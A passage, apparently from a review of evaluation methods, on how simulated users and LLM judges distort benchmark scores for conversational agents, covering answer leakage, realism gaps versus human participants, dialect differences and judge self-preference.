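Having a separate model play the user does not prevent leaks if that model knows the answer. Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, examined iEvaLM, a test of systems that recommend films in conversation. Its simulated user is given the titles of the films it is supposed to want. The simulated user and the recommender start from part of a recorded conversation between people, from a collection such as ReDial, and continue it for up to five turns. The score is recall@k, the share of wanted films that appear among the system's top k recommendations.

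Some simulated users named the film. In other cases, the recorded conversation had already mentioned it. Zhu, Huang and Sang recalculated the scores after excluding successes that followed either kind of leak. The table shows the results on ReDial for ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and three specialised recommenders.

| | Recall@1: all | Recall@1: no leaked successes | Recall@10: all | Recall@10: no leaked successes | Recall@50: all | Recall@50: no leaked successes |
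|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.229 | 0.143 | 0.575 | 0.451 |
| BARCOR | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.190 | 0.187 | 0.499 | 0.430 |
| UniCRS | 0.219 | 0.029 | 0.454 | 0.245 | 0.718 | 0.621 |
| ChatGPT | 0.220 | 0.044 | 0.539 | 0.271 | 0.816 | 0.641 |

Excluding the leaked successes cut ChatGPT's recall@1 by four fifths but left BARCOR's unchanged. KBRD had been ahead of BARCOR on all three measures, but without those successes it fell behind at recall@1 and recall@10, though not at recall@50. The leaks had therefore both inflated scores and distorted the ranking of the systems.

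Discarding successes that follow a leak can overcorrect, because the system may not have needed the leak to succeed. For example, suppose a recommender ignores every hint and finds the right film in 30 of 100 conversations. If the title leaks in half of the conversations, regardless of difficulty, about 15 of the successes will follow a leak. Discarding those leaves 15 successes in 85 conversations, or 18% instead of the real 30%. Discarding all 50 conversations with a leak, including the failures, would give the right figure here, but could still mislead if titles leak more often in easy conversations.

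A better check is to run the test again with the answer hidden. Zhu, Huang and Sang built a second simulator that knew attributes of the wanted films but did not learn a title until the system had recommended it. ChatGPT's recall@1 was then 0.209, close to the original 0.220, and 0.169 without leaked successes. The earlier figure of 0.044 was probably much too low. UniCRS, by contrast, fell from 0.219 to 0.073. The two systems had looked equally good when the simulated user knew the titles, but ChatGPT was nearly three times as good when it did not. BARCOR was now ahead of KBRD on all three measures. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the second simulator also had separate prompts for small talk, questions and recommendations.)

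Simulated users still revealed titles occasionally. One that says it likes a certain director may go on to list that director's best films, including the one it is looking for. This can happen because leaving a fact out of a model's instructions doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Tests of AI tutors have the same problem when a language model has to play a child who cannot yet do the sum. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this "competence leakage", and a review, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), warns that simulated students who have the answer can make weak tutoring look successful.

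A detailed description can also give a film away without its title. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Playing the Guessing Game!*, argue that a simulated user who already knows about the target turns the conversation into a guessing game, because the recommender can skip finding out what the user likes. In PEPPER, their "target-free" method, the simulated user knows nothing about the target and discovers its preferences gradually during the conversation. They also object to scoring these systems mainly by recall in single turns, because it ignores how well a system draws out the user's preferences over the conversation. PEPPER adds separate measures of this.

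### Text that was written with the answer in view

The background text is easy to overlook because it often contains no obvious giveaway. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, studied tests in which an agent reads about a patient, orders examinations and makes a diagnosis. If an examination result is missing, a model invents it, and developers take care that this model does not reveal the diagnosis. Yet telling the model the diagnosis had little effect, changing how strongly the simulated laboratory results pointed to the right answer by at most 1.4 percentage points.

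The description of the patient mattered far more. Test developers usually have a language model write it from hospital notes that doctors completed once they knew the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao compared such summaries with descriptions based on what the hospital had recorded when the patient arrived. Four language models chose the right one of 50 diagnosis groups 25.4% of the time with the arrival records, 39.7% with the summaries and 45.3% with the history sections of the discharge notes.

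The summaries had already passed a filter that rejected any text stating the diagnosis, and deleting the remaining diagnostic terms from all the texts left the gap unchanged. A word such as "melena" (black stools) points to bleeding in the gut without naming it. Using such details is fair if the patient reported them on arrival, as may have happened in some cases. The hospital database has no record of that first conversation, so the gap is only an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. In a further test, the summaries raised the scores of six interactive agents but barely changed their ranking.

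### Controlling what the simulated user reveals

Hiding the target from the simulated user is right only when a real user would not know it either. A patient doesn't know the diagnosis, and someone who wants "something good to watch" has no title in mind. But Rossi has to know what he wants to exchange, so the developer can only control when he says it.

To simulate users who don't know the target, some developers replace specific facts with general ones. Nair, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, have a model turn a list of watched films into a short summary of the user's taste that names none of them. The simulated shopper in *Beyond expert users* (2026) starts with a persona that omits the target product and its features, and the shopper's known preferences grow during the conversation.

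When simulated users do know the information, evaluators usually tell them to wait until the agent asks for it. This often fails, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulated customers volunteer more information than people do. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested how well seven models followed their private instructions when playing the customer in 375 τ-bench-style tasks, with GPT-5.5 always as the agent. In 24.4% of the agent's successes, the simulated customer had broken at least one instruction. The most common fault was giving information too early. One customer opened a telephone support conversation with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002."

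These early disclosures had little effect on the agent's success rate, which averaged about four points lower with them. In successful conversations, however, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer revealed too much. GPT-5.5 probably would have asked for the missing details anyway. An agent that never asks would benefit more, but the study included only one agent, so it cannot show that. The count of broken instructions is also approximate, because Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and applied them. The customer skipped a required action in 54 telephone support conversations, and 23 of those still passed every criterion.

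Stricter simulators answer from a list of details. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses a simulator that reveals a hidden detail only when a question matches it. *MultiVerse* (2026) gives its simulator a similar list for each task and has it decline questions about anything else, which makes its replies easy to check. Such strictness makes simulators less realistic, because people sometimes volunteer useful facts, and a simulator that never does may make a test too hard.

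When a simulated user tests a companion chatbot, which offers emotional support, the right question should not always be enough to make the user open up. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user who reveals facts first, then feelings, then deep vulnerabilities. It has five "gates" in a fixed order: the opening, a relevant question or natural continuation, feeling heard, feeling safe, and deep trust. For example, if a user mentions a row with her sister and the chatbot accurately reflects how she feels, the "heard" gate opens and she may talk about her feelings. If the chatbot keeps this up for at least two exchanges, the "safe" gate opens. She can reveal her deepest vulnerabilities only after the chatbot has also responded well to something she said about her feelings. If the chatbot lectures her, the most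 recently opened gate closes.

Liu, He and colleagues used these rules to generate training conversations for a model that plays the user in *CompanionBench* (2026). They then compared versions of this simulator by the scores the same 12 chatbots received with each one. Removing the information that tied each secret to its gate from the training data moved some chatbots by up to three places in the ranking but did not detectably change their scores. Rerunning the original simulator with different random choices moved them by at most one place. Prompting a general-purpose model to play the user raised every chatbot's score by about half a point but hardly changed the order. A developer would therefore need to check both rankings and scores to catch both problems.

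These comparisons used the benchmark's own simulator as the reference, so they don't show which version is closest to people. In real conversations, deep material appeared more often after a gate had opened. But once Liu, He and colleagues separated the judgements of the two speakers, the gates did not reliably predict how much a person would eventually reveal, so the gates are best understood as rules of the test.

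### Checking a test for leaks

Suppose a shop tests a chatbot that helps customers repair coffee machines. A generator has written instructions for a simulated customer called Mara, whose machine needs a new upper tank seal. She opens with "My machine is leaking from the rubber ring at the top of the tank." The chatbot says she needs an upper tank seal and offers to order one. Mara accepts, and the test records a success, although the chatbot hasn't asked any questions.

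The developer can start by listing what each side may know.

| Information | Mara | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| There is water under the machine in the morning | Yes, says so at once | Only from Mara |
| It leaks only when the tank is more than half full | Yes, says so if asked when it leaks | Only from Mara |
| Which symptoms point to which part | No | Yes, from the repair guide |
| The upper tank seal is faulty | No | Has to work it out |

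The list shows that Mara's instructions include a detail she would not have noticed. The generator already had the identity of the faulty part when it wrote them.

The next step is to search the transcripts, including any text supplied beforehand, and note who mentions the target first. Mara's conversation would pass because "upper tank seal" appears only in the chatbot's reply. The developer should also search for synonyms such as "ring" and "gasket". Then the developer should show another model only Mara's opening message and ask it to choose the faulty part from the repair guide. If it usually chooses correctly, the message gives too much away. People should also read a sample of the transcripts. For *ClinDEF* (2025), a test of medical reasoning, five clinicians each read 200 simulated cases and checked whether the patient or examiner had disclosed the diagnosis before the doctor reached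 it.

Next, the developer reruns the test with the target hidden. Mara's opening becomes "There's water under my machine every morning", and everything else stays the same. Someone should confirm that the facts on the list are still enough to identify the seal, because otherwise scores might drop only because the task has become impossible. Each candidate chatbot then takes both versions many times. Suppose chatbot A succeeds in 82 of 100 attempts with the original opening and 58 with the new one, while chatbot B succeeds in 78 and 69. The leak raised both scores and put A ahead of B.

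Finally, the developer counts how many successes come on the first turn, before the simulated user has answered anything. Zhu, Huang and Sang found that a very high share of the successful film recommendations came this early. If 70 of A's 82 original successes came in its first reply, the test was mostly measuring how well A reads an opening message. Some first-turn successes may remain after the rerun, because the task is easy, the chatbot guessed well or it had memorised the item. In tasks like Rossi's, the agent cannot succeed on the first turn because it must get a yes before it acts. For these tasks, the developer can forbid the agent to ask for anything except that yes, and see how often it still succeeds.

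## Using a simulated user in place of a person

A simulated user who leaks nothing may still be an easier customer than a person. To measure the difference, researchers must have people play the same customers with the same agent and score both sets of conversations the same way. Two studies have done this with τ-bench, and a third has compared people with simulated patients who ask a chatbot for medical advice.

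### People and simulated users on the same tasks

In the larger τ-bench study, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants read a customer's instructions, like those for Yusuf Rossi, and chatted with an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. Four were specially trained to imitate people, and the rest were general-purpose models.

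The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users. Its highest success rate with any of the 31 models was 77.8%, which overstates its success with people by 14 points.

Both figures come from τ-bench's own check of the database, but participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check scored as failures. The comparison is still fair because the same check scored every conversation, but neither figure is the proportion of customers who would have been satisfied.

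The figure for people may also be a little too high. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 discard conversations in which a participant played the role badly or filled in the survey carelessly. When they tested this filter on 51 conversations, it rejected six of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. If the filter tended to reject the most confused or abrupt participants, it removed some of the customers who are hardest to serve.

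### How the simulated customers behaved

In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for his name and postcode, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same question in full, polite sentences. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns and the participant in eight.

Counts over all the conversations show similar differences. The table gives the percentage of the customer's messages with each feature.

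| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertainty, such as "maybe" or "I think" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of plan, such as "let's try..." | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In the smaller τ-bench study, *Lost in Simulation* by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, GPT-4o was again about twice as polite as people, but its messages were similar in average length (13.4 words, compared with about 12.5 for American participants). People send some very short messages and some long ones, so average length can hide the difference shown in the table.

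Simulated customers also volunteered more details than people did. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, included an average of 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers in each message, compared with 2.6 for people. An agent that receives all these details at once has fewer questions to ask.

People were blunter than simulated users when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one. The counts are weaker evidence than this example suggests, because Zhou and colleagues searched every message for accusing words and changes of plan without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

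To turn such differences into scores, Zhou and colleagues used the Dice coefficient, which compares the simulator's figure with the figure for people:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller figure) ÷ (sum of the two figures)

For short messages, the score is 100 × 2 × 1.0 ÷ (1.0 + 29.0) = 6.7 out of 100. For politeness, it is 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (15.3 + 49.0) = 47.6. Identical figures score 100. The score depends on the ratio between the two figures, so a one-point difference lowers it much more when the behaviour is rare. For example, 1% against 2% scores 67, while 30% against 31% scores 98. The score also compares only averages. A simulator could score 100 on politeness by making every simulated customer moderately polite, even though real customers range from rude to effusive.

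### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of six parts. Four are the average similarity scores for style, information, clarification and reactions to errors. The fifth compares the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people, and the sixth compares how the two groups rated the agent afterwards.

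DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest among the models, averaging 76.0 across six part scores that ranged from 45.1 to 88.1. People scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared the groups of participants with each other. Most models did worst on style, where the best model scored 60.8 and people scored 87.4.

More capable models were not reliably more realistic. OpenAI's scores rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Google's fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's fell from 66.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59.2 for Claude Opus 4. One likely reason is that companies train their models to be clear, patient and helpful, which many customers are not. Switching the simulated user to the newest model may therefore make a test less realistic.

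### Realistic behaviour and correct success rates

The fifth part of the index uses calibration error. The researcher sorts the tasks into groups by difficulty, finds the gap between the agent's success with simulated users and with people in each group, and averages the gaps without regard to their direction:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group) × |success with simulated users − success with people|

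Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. With simulated users, the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. With people, it succeeds on 80% and 40%. Its overall success rate is 60% in both cases, but the calibration error is 10 points because the rates differ by that much on each kind of task. The overall rates match only because the two errors cancel, and they would not cancel for a shop whose customers mostly bring easy requests.

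In Zhou and colleagues' study, even groups of human participants differed from one another, with a calibration error of 8.1 points. As simulated customers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar errors of 8.1 and 8.6, although they were among the less realistic models, with index scores of about 60 and 62. GPT-5.1 was far more realistic overall but had an error of 17.2. A simulated customer that writes more like a person therefore does not necessarily produce more accurate success rates.

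*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports a similar result for τ²-bench, where no simulator was best on every outcome measure. Among the simulators built on a Llama model, the one without a persona came closest to the 61% success rate with people. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) accordingly reports separate results for realism, effects on each agent, and agreement with a ranking.

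A simulated user can be unrealistic even if it doesn't overstate the agent's success rate. With all four specially trained models, the agent's success rate was below the 63.6% it achieved with people. But the four models scored only 46.9 to 67.2 on the index, and UserLM-8B sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates to poor role-playing. An agent is unlikely to succeed when the simulated customer loses track of its request.

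Jain and Sandhu found that the agent's success rate was 51.5 points lower on average when the simulated customer departed from its goal, for example by leaving early or accepting something its instructions ruled out. Giving information too early made a difference of only about four points.

That result also complicates Zhou and colleagues' explanation of the overstated scores. They think simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode" by volunteering everything, staying calm and cooperating when it makes mistakes. This is plausible, but they did not change one behaviour at a time to see which raised the success rate. Simulated customers may also make fewer mistakes themselves. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged who was responsible for each failure. With people, the user alone caused 62.2% of the failures and the agent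 24.5%. With simulated users, the user caused 40.0% and the agent 48.9%.

Some of the participants' mistakes probably came from the experiment itself. A person playing a customer from written instructions may overlook a sentence about the size of a water bottle, but someone who bought the wrong bottle knows which one she wants. This may have made the participants harder to serve than real customers, though they may also have been more patient because they had no money at stake.

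### Prompts that ask for a more realistic customer

One possible remedy is to describe the missing behaviour in the simulated user's instructions. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. In a persona prompt, they instructed the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Usual prompt | Persona prompt |
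|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a change of plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Messages containing a dash (– or —) | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Calibration error | | 18 points | 29 points |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt brought the simulated user's politeness and early disclosure closer to people's. The simulated user's expressions of uncertainty had nearly matched people's, but they doubled when the prompt asked for uncertainty. Expressions of emotion became rarer, even though the prompt asked for frustration. Some of the increase in calibration error may be due to chance, because there were only 50 tasks in five groups. The result still shows that developers cannot assume a prompt based on good evidence about people will make a simulated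 user more like them.

Stronger models may also be worse at playing non-expert users. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) compared simulated expert and non-expert customers on τ²-bench's airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The difference between the two shrank when a stronger model such as GPT-5 played the customers, apparently because its non-expert behaved too much like an expert.

Other persona prompts have a large effect. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used six personas that differed in cooperativeness, patience and assertiveness. Average success on retail tasks fell from 47% with the standard simulated user to 27% with the six personas. The agents were twelve versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of which the researchers had deliberately impaired, so the percentages mean little. The drop shows that difficult simulated customers can expose failures that a cooperative one does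 not. The study had no people for comparison, so it does not show which set of customers was closer to real ones.

Developers sometimes choose a simulated user who is easy to serve. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the payment company PayPal with three personas: a "power" user, an ambiguous user and a confused user. The test uses the power user by default so that most failures are the agent's fault. This is a sensible way to find faults in an agent, but the success rate then applies only to customers who know what they are doing.

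### Hard tasks, moderate tasks and chance

*Lost in Simulation* describes a more complicated error than a general overstatement. Seshadri and colleagues first ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They grouped the tasks by the number of successful runs, from zero to five, and picked three from each of the six groups. People then played the customers in these 18 tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent.

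American participants had a success rate of 45.2%, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. The gaps were largest on tasks that had never succeeded with the simulated user, where people succeeded 30.8% of the time, and on tasks with 60% simulated success, where people succeeded 39.0% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make an agent look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderate ones.

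The average success rate was 50% with simulated users and 45.2% with people, a small difference of 4.8 percentage points. The 50% average is by design, because the six groups had simulated success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

Part of the pattern may also be regression to the mean, caused by the way the tasks were sorted. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), which puts the task in the 0% group. Its success rate will then seem to rise when the task is run again, whether with a person or the same simulated user. Likewise, tasks that succeeded in all five runs will tend to do worse on the next attempt.

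A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks that succeeded k times in five runs have an average true rate of (k + 1) ÷ 7. This is 14% for tasks that never succeeded, 57% for tasks that succeeded three times, and 86% for tasks that always succeeded. The average gap over the six groups would then be 8.6 points even if the simulated user behaved exactly like people. The reported gap of 15.1 points therefore overstates how much the simulated user differed from people.

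On these assumptions, chance accounts for almost half of the gap on the hardest tasks. It could account for more, because the agent solved about 68% of all retail tasks, so five failures on one task are more likely to have been bad luck. But chance explains very little of the gap on the moderate tasks, where it predicts 57% and people achieved 39.0%. That gap is better evidence of a real difference, although it depends on just three tasks.

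A further experiment confirms that the groups were unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 tasks moved to a different group, while overall success changed only from 50.0% to 46.7%. The new instruction may have caused some of these moves, but five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty well. Researchers can avoid the problem by sorting tasks with one set of runs and measuring simulated success with another. The problem affects Zhou and colleagues' results much less, because they sorted tasks by average success over all 31 simulated users.

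### Users whom simulators represent poorly

Seshadri and colleagues also compared groups of participants. In the United States, they recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Most groups had about 40 people, but the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had 22. The table gives the agent's success rate with each group and the calibration error in points.

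| Age | Standard: success | Standard: calibration error | African American: success | African American: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 11.7 | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The difference of 11 points between the dialects remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was almost 19 points among the oldest participants. The study cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups, because all the speakers of African American English were Black and all the speakers of Standard English were White. One clue to the cause is that the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong replacement,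 in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American English and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard English.

Seshadri and colleagues compared both groups with the same simulated conversations, so regression to the mean does not explain this difference. The simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard English but more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American English. A single simulated user cannot match both groups, so a company that reports only one success rate may not notice that its agent serves some customers much worse.

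Participants in other countries were all aged 18 to 34. Success was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. Calibration errors were 18.9, 15.6 and 17.6 points respectively, all higher than the 13.0 points for young speakers of Standard American English.

Specifying where the simulated user came from did not reliably reduce calibration error. Seshadri and colleagues gave it a typical first name and a home city in each country. The error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. They saw no obvious local expressions in the conversations. They also sorted the tasks again for each version, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

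### When the user has to make the decision

The result depends much more on the user when someone asks a chatbot about a headache than it does in τ-bench, where the agent makes the exchange or changes the booking and the customer mainly has to say what to do. The person asking about a headache has to describe the symptoms, understand the reply and then decide whether to see a doctor.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they had considered. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly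 a search engine or a health website.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming conditions.

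In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. When a chatbot did mention a relevant condition, people often did not include it in their answers. Only 34% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were relevant, and people were not much better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

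Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. They ran ten conversations for each combination of chatbot and scenario, or 300 in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. The simulation therefore overstated people's success by at least 26 percentage points for naming a condition and 13 for choosing a course of action.

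The simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios people would find difficult. Bean and colleagues fitted a line to predict people's success on each scenario from the simulated patients' success. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients do ten points better on one scenario than on another, people do too. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the chatbot. For the conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated results were no use for prediction. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios.

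People who read the same scenario made different decisions, but simulated patients rarely did. For 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Running more of these conversations would have made the average look more precise without bringing it closer to the result with people.

The prompt described GPT-4o as having no medical knowledge, but the model still had it. It could probably identify which symptoms were worth mentioning and which suggestions were sensible, though Bean and colleagues did not test this. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. This could change the size of the gap between people and simulated patients by helping people more, since the simulated patients may already have been giving good descriptions.

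### How much depends on the choice of simulator

Both τ-bench studies with people used a single agent for their comparison, so they measure level error but not ranking error. To study ranking error, researchers have mostly tested agents with several simulated users and no people.

The choice of simulated user can change an agent's score considerably. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and had four models play the customer in all 115 retail tasks.

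| Simulated user | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

GPT-4o scored eight points lower here when the customer was also played by GPT-4o than when it was played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, although an agent might be expected to do best with a customer that phrases and interprets things as it does. In Jain and Sandhu's results, GPT-5.5 likewise succeeded least often, at 64.4%, with GPT-5.4-mini from its own family, and most often, at 79.6%, with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

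Some benchmarks are less sensitive to the choice of simulated user. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across simulated users on one of its measures of task completion. But scores can still differ enough to matter between two simulated users. The GPT-5.5 agent scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5.

Bodhwani and colleagues got the opposite result when they paired a model with its own family. Their versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 32% with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer and 21% with GPT-5.4. Sonnet could work well with itself, or it could be an easier customer for every agent. An experiment with one agent model cannot distinguish these explanations, and the same is true of the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.5.

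To tell whether Sonnet is an easy simulated user for all agents or is easier for Claude agents in particular, researchers need at least two agents and two simulated users from the same two model families, tested in all four combinations. Both agents' scores will rise equally with Sonnet as the user if it is easy for all agents, but the Claude agent's score will rise more than the GPT agent's if Sonnet is easier for its own family.

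*Claw-Eval* (2026) comes closest to this design. It tested three agents in conversations with three models that each played the user and judged the result. The table shows how often each agent succeeded in all three attempts.

| User and judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro as agent | GPT-5.4 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 68.4% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini | 63.2% | 57.9% | 55.3% |
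| GPT | 50.0% | 34.2% | 47.4% |

Claude came first in every row, and its lead over the runner-up was no larger when Claude was also the user and judge. *Claw-Eval* takes this as evidence against a bias towards Claude. Comparisons between pairs of agents are less consistent. Gemini led GPT by 2.6 points when Gemini was user and judge but trailed it by 13.2 when GPT was, so each did better against the other when its own family filled those roles. Claude's lead over GPT also shrank from 7.9 points to 2.6 when GPT replaced Claude as user and judge. But Claude's lead over Gemini was larger with Gemini in those roles than with Claude.

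All nine percentages are consistent with a set of 38 tasks. If there were 38 tasks, 2.6 points is a single task, and most of these shifts could be chance. The largest shift, between Gemini and GPT, would be six tasks. Even if that shift is real, it could come from the judge favouring its own model family, since the same model filled both roles.

*TRACE Bench* (2026) tested six models at playing characters with each of three simulated users, and they ranked in the same order each time. One of the six, Qwen3.5-27B, also served as a simulated user. It beat the average of the other five by 13.2 points when the simulated user was Qwen itself and by 12.4 when it was Google's Gemma. This difference is too small to mean much, and Qwen's score of over 92 out of 100 left it less room to change than the others had. Gemma was not one of the six, so there is no matching result to show whether another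 model gains from talking to itself.

Bodhwani and colleagues tested 25 agents from six companies, first with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer and then with GPT-5.4. They conclude that a shared model family does not explain their rankings, because a judge's ranking of the agents agreed with τ²-bench's own scoring about equally well both times (correlations of 0.94 and 0.93). This shows that the judge worked with either customer, but not whether Claude agents gained more from the Claude customer than other agents did. Such a gain could raise both the judge's scores and the benchmark's scores, leaving the correlation high.

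None of these experiments shows whether an agent does better with a simulated user because they share a model or because that user is easier for every agent. The evidence so far suggests that changing the simulated user often changes success rates but doesn't change the ranking of agents whose scores are far apart. A shop choosing between a Claude agent and a GPT agent of similar quality can separate the two effects itself by running each agent with both a Claude user and a GPT user, and scoring the results with a database check instead of a judge. If each agent wins with the simulated user from its own model family, the shop should test both agents with people before choosing.

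## Choosing the judge that scores the conversations

A program can check whether an agent exchanged the right keyboard, but many conversations leave nothing in a database to check. If a chatbot explains a bill or comforts someone after an argument, only a person or a language model can assess how well it did. Even where a program can check the result, its verdict may differ from both the person's and the model's.

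### A rule, a model and the customer

Suppose the agent exchanges Yusuf Rossi's thermostat for the wrong model and then tells him everything is settled. τ-bench's rule fails the agent because it compares the final database with the expected one. A judge that reads only the messages may pass it, because the messages don't reveal the mistake. Rossi would also be satisfied until the parcel arrived. But the rule can also wrongly fail an agent that solves the problem in an acceptable way the task's author didn't foresee.

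Zhou and colleagues could compare all three kinds of scoring because the people who played customers in their τ-bench study filled in a survey after each conversation. These participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the rule to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They therefore reported success about as often after a fail as after a pass.

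Some of this disagreement arises when the shop's policy forbids what a customer wants. The agent should then refuse, which passes the rule, but the customer will say that the agent didn't complete the task. This explains why 81% of the conversations in which participants blamed a policy passed the rule, and such refusals probably account for part of the 33%. Participants could also overlook a mistake, since they had no list of the correct changes, and some of τ-bench's tasks and rules contain errors. Still, ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were almost the same whether the agent had passed or failed, so a τ-bench score is a very weak indicator of customer satisfaction.

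GPT-5.1 answered the same survey and rated the experience much higher than people did. Its ratings were 1.11 points higher for the agent's human-likeness, on a three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again, on a five-point scale. It rated task success slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points. The agent ran on GPT-5.2, a closely related model, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the higher ratings, because ratings from other companies' models differed from people's by about as much overall.

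Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because people disagree. Dou and colleagues compared 34 pairs of participants in which both people had worked on the same maths problem with the same AI tutor. In 56% of the pairs, the two ratings of the tutor differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale. A few human ratings per system are therefore not enough to tell similar systems apart.

Equal generosity to every system would leave the ranking intact, but self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own model's output, can change it.

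### Favouring one's own answers

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) drew much of the early attention to self-preference with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 assess summaries written by themselves, by other models and by people, and each model favoured its own. They also measured self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from others'. When they trained models to be better or worse at self-recognition, self-preference rose and fell roughly in proportion. This suggested that a judge might favour a text because it recognises it as its own.

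If a model writes better summaries than its rivals, it should score its own summaries higher. Researchers therefore need another measure of quality to distinguish bias from a justified preference.

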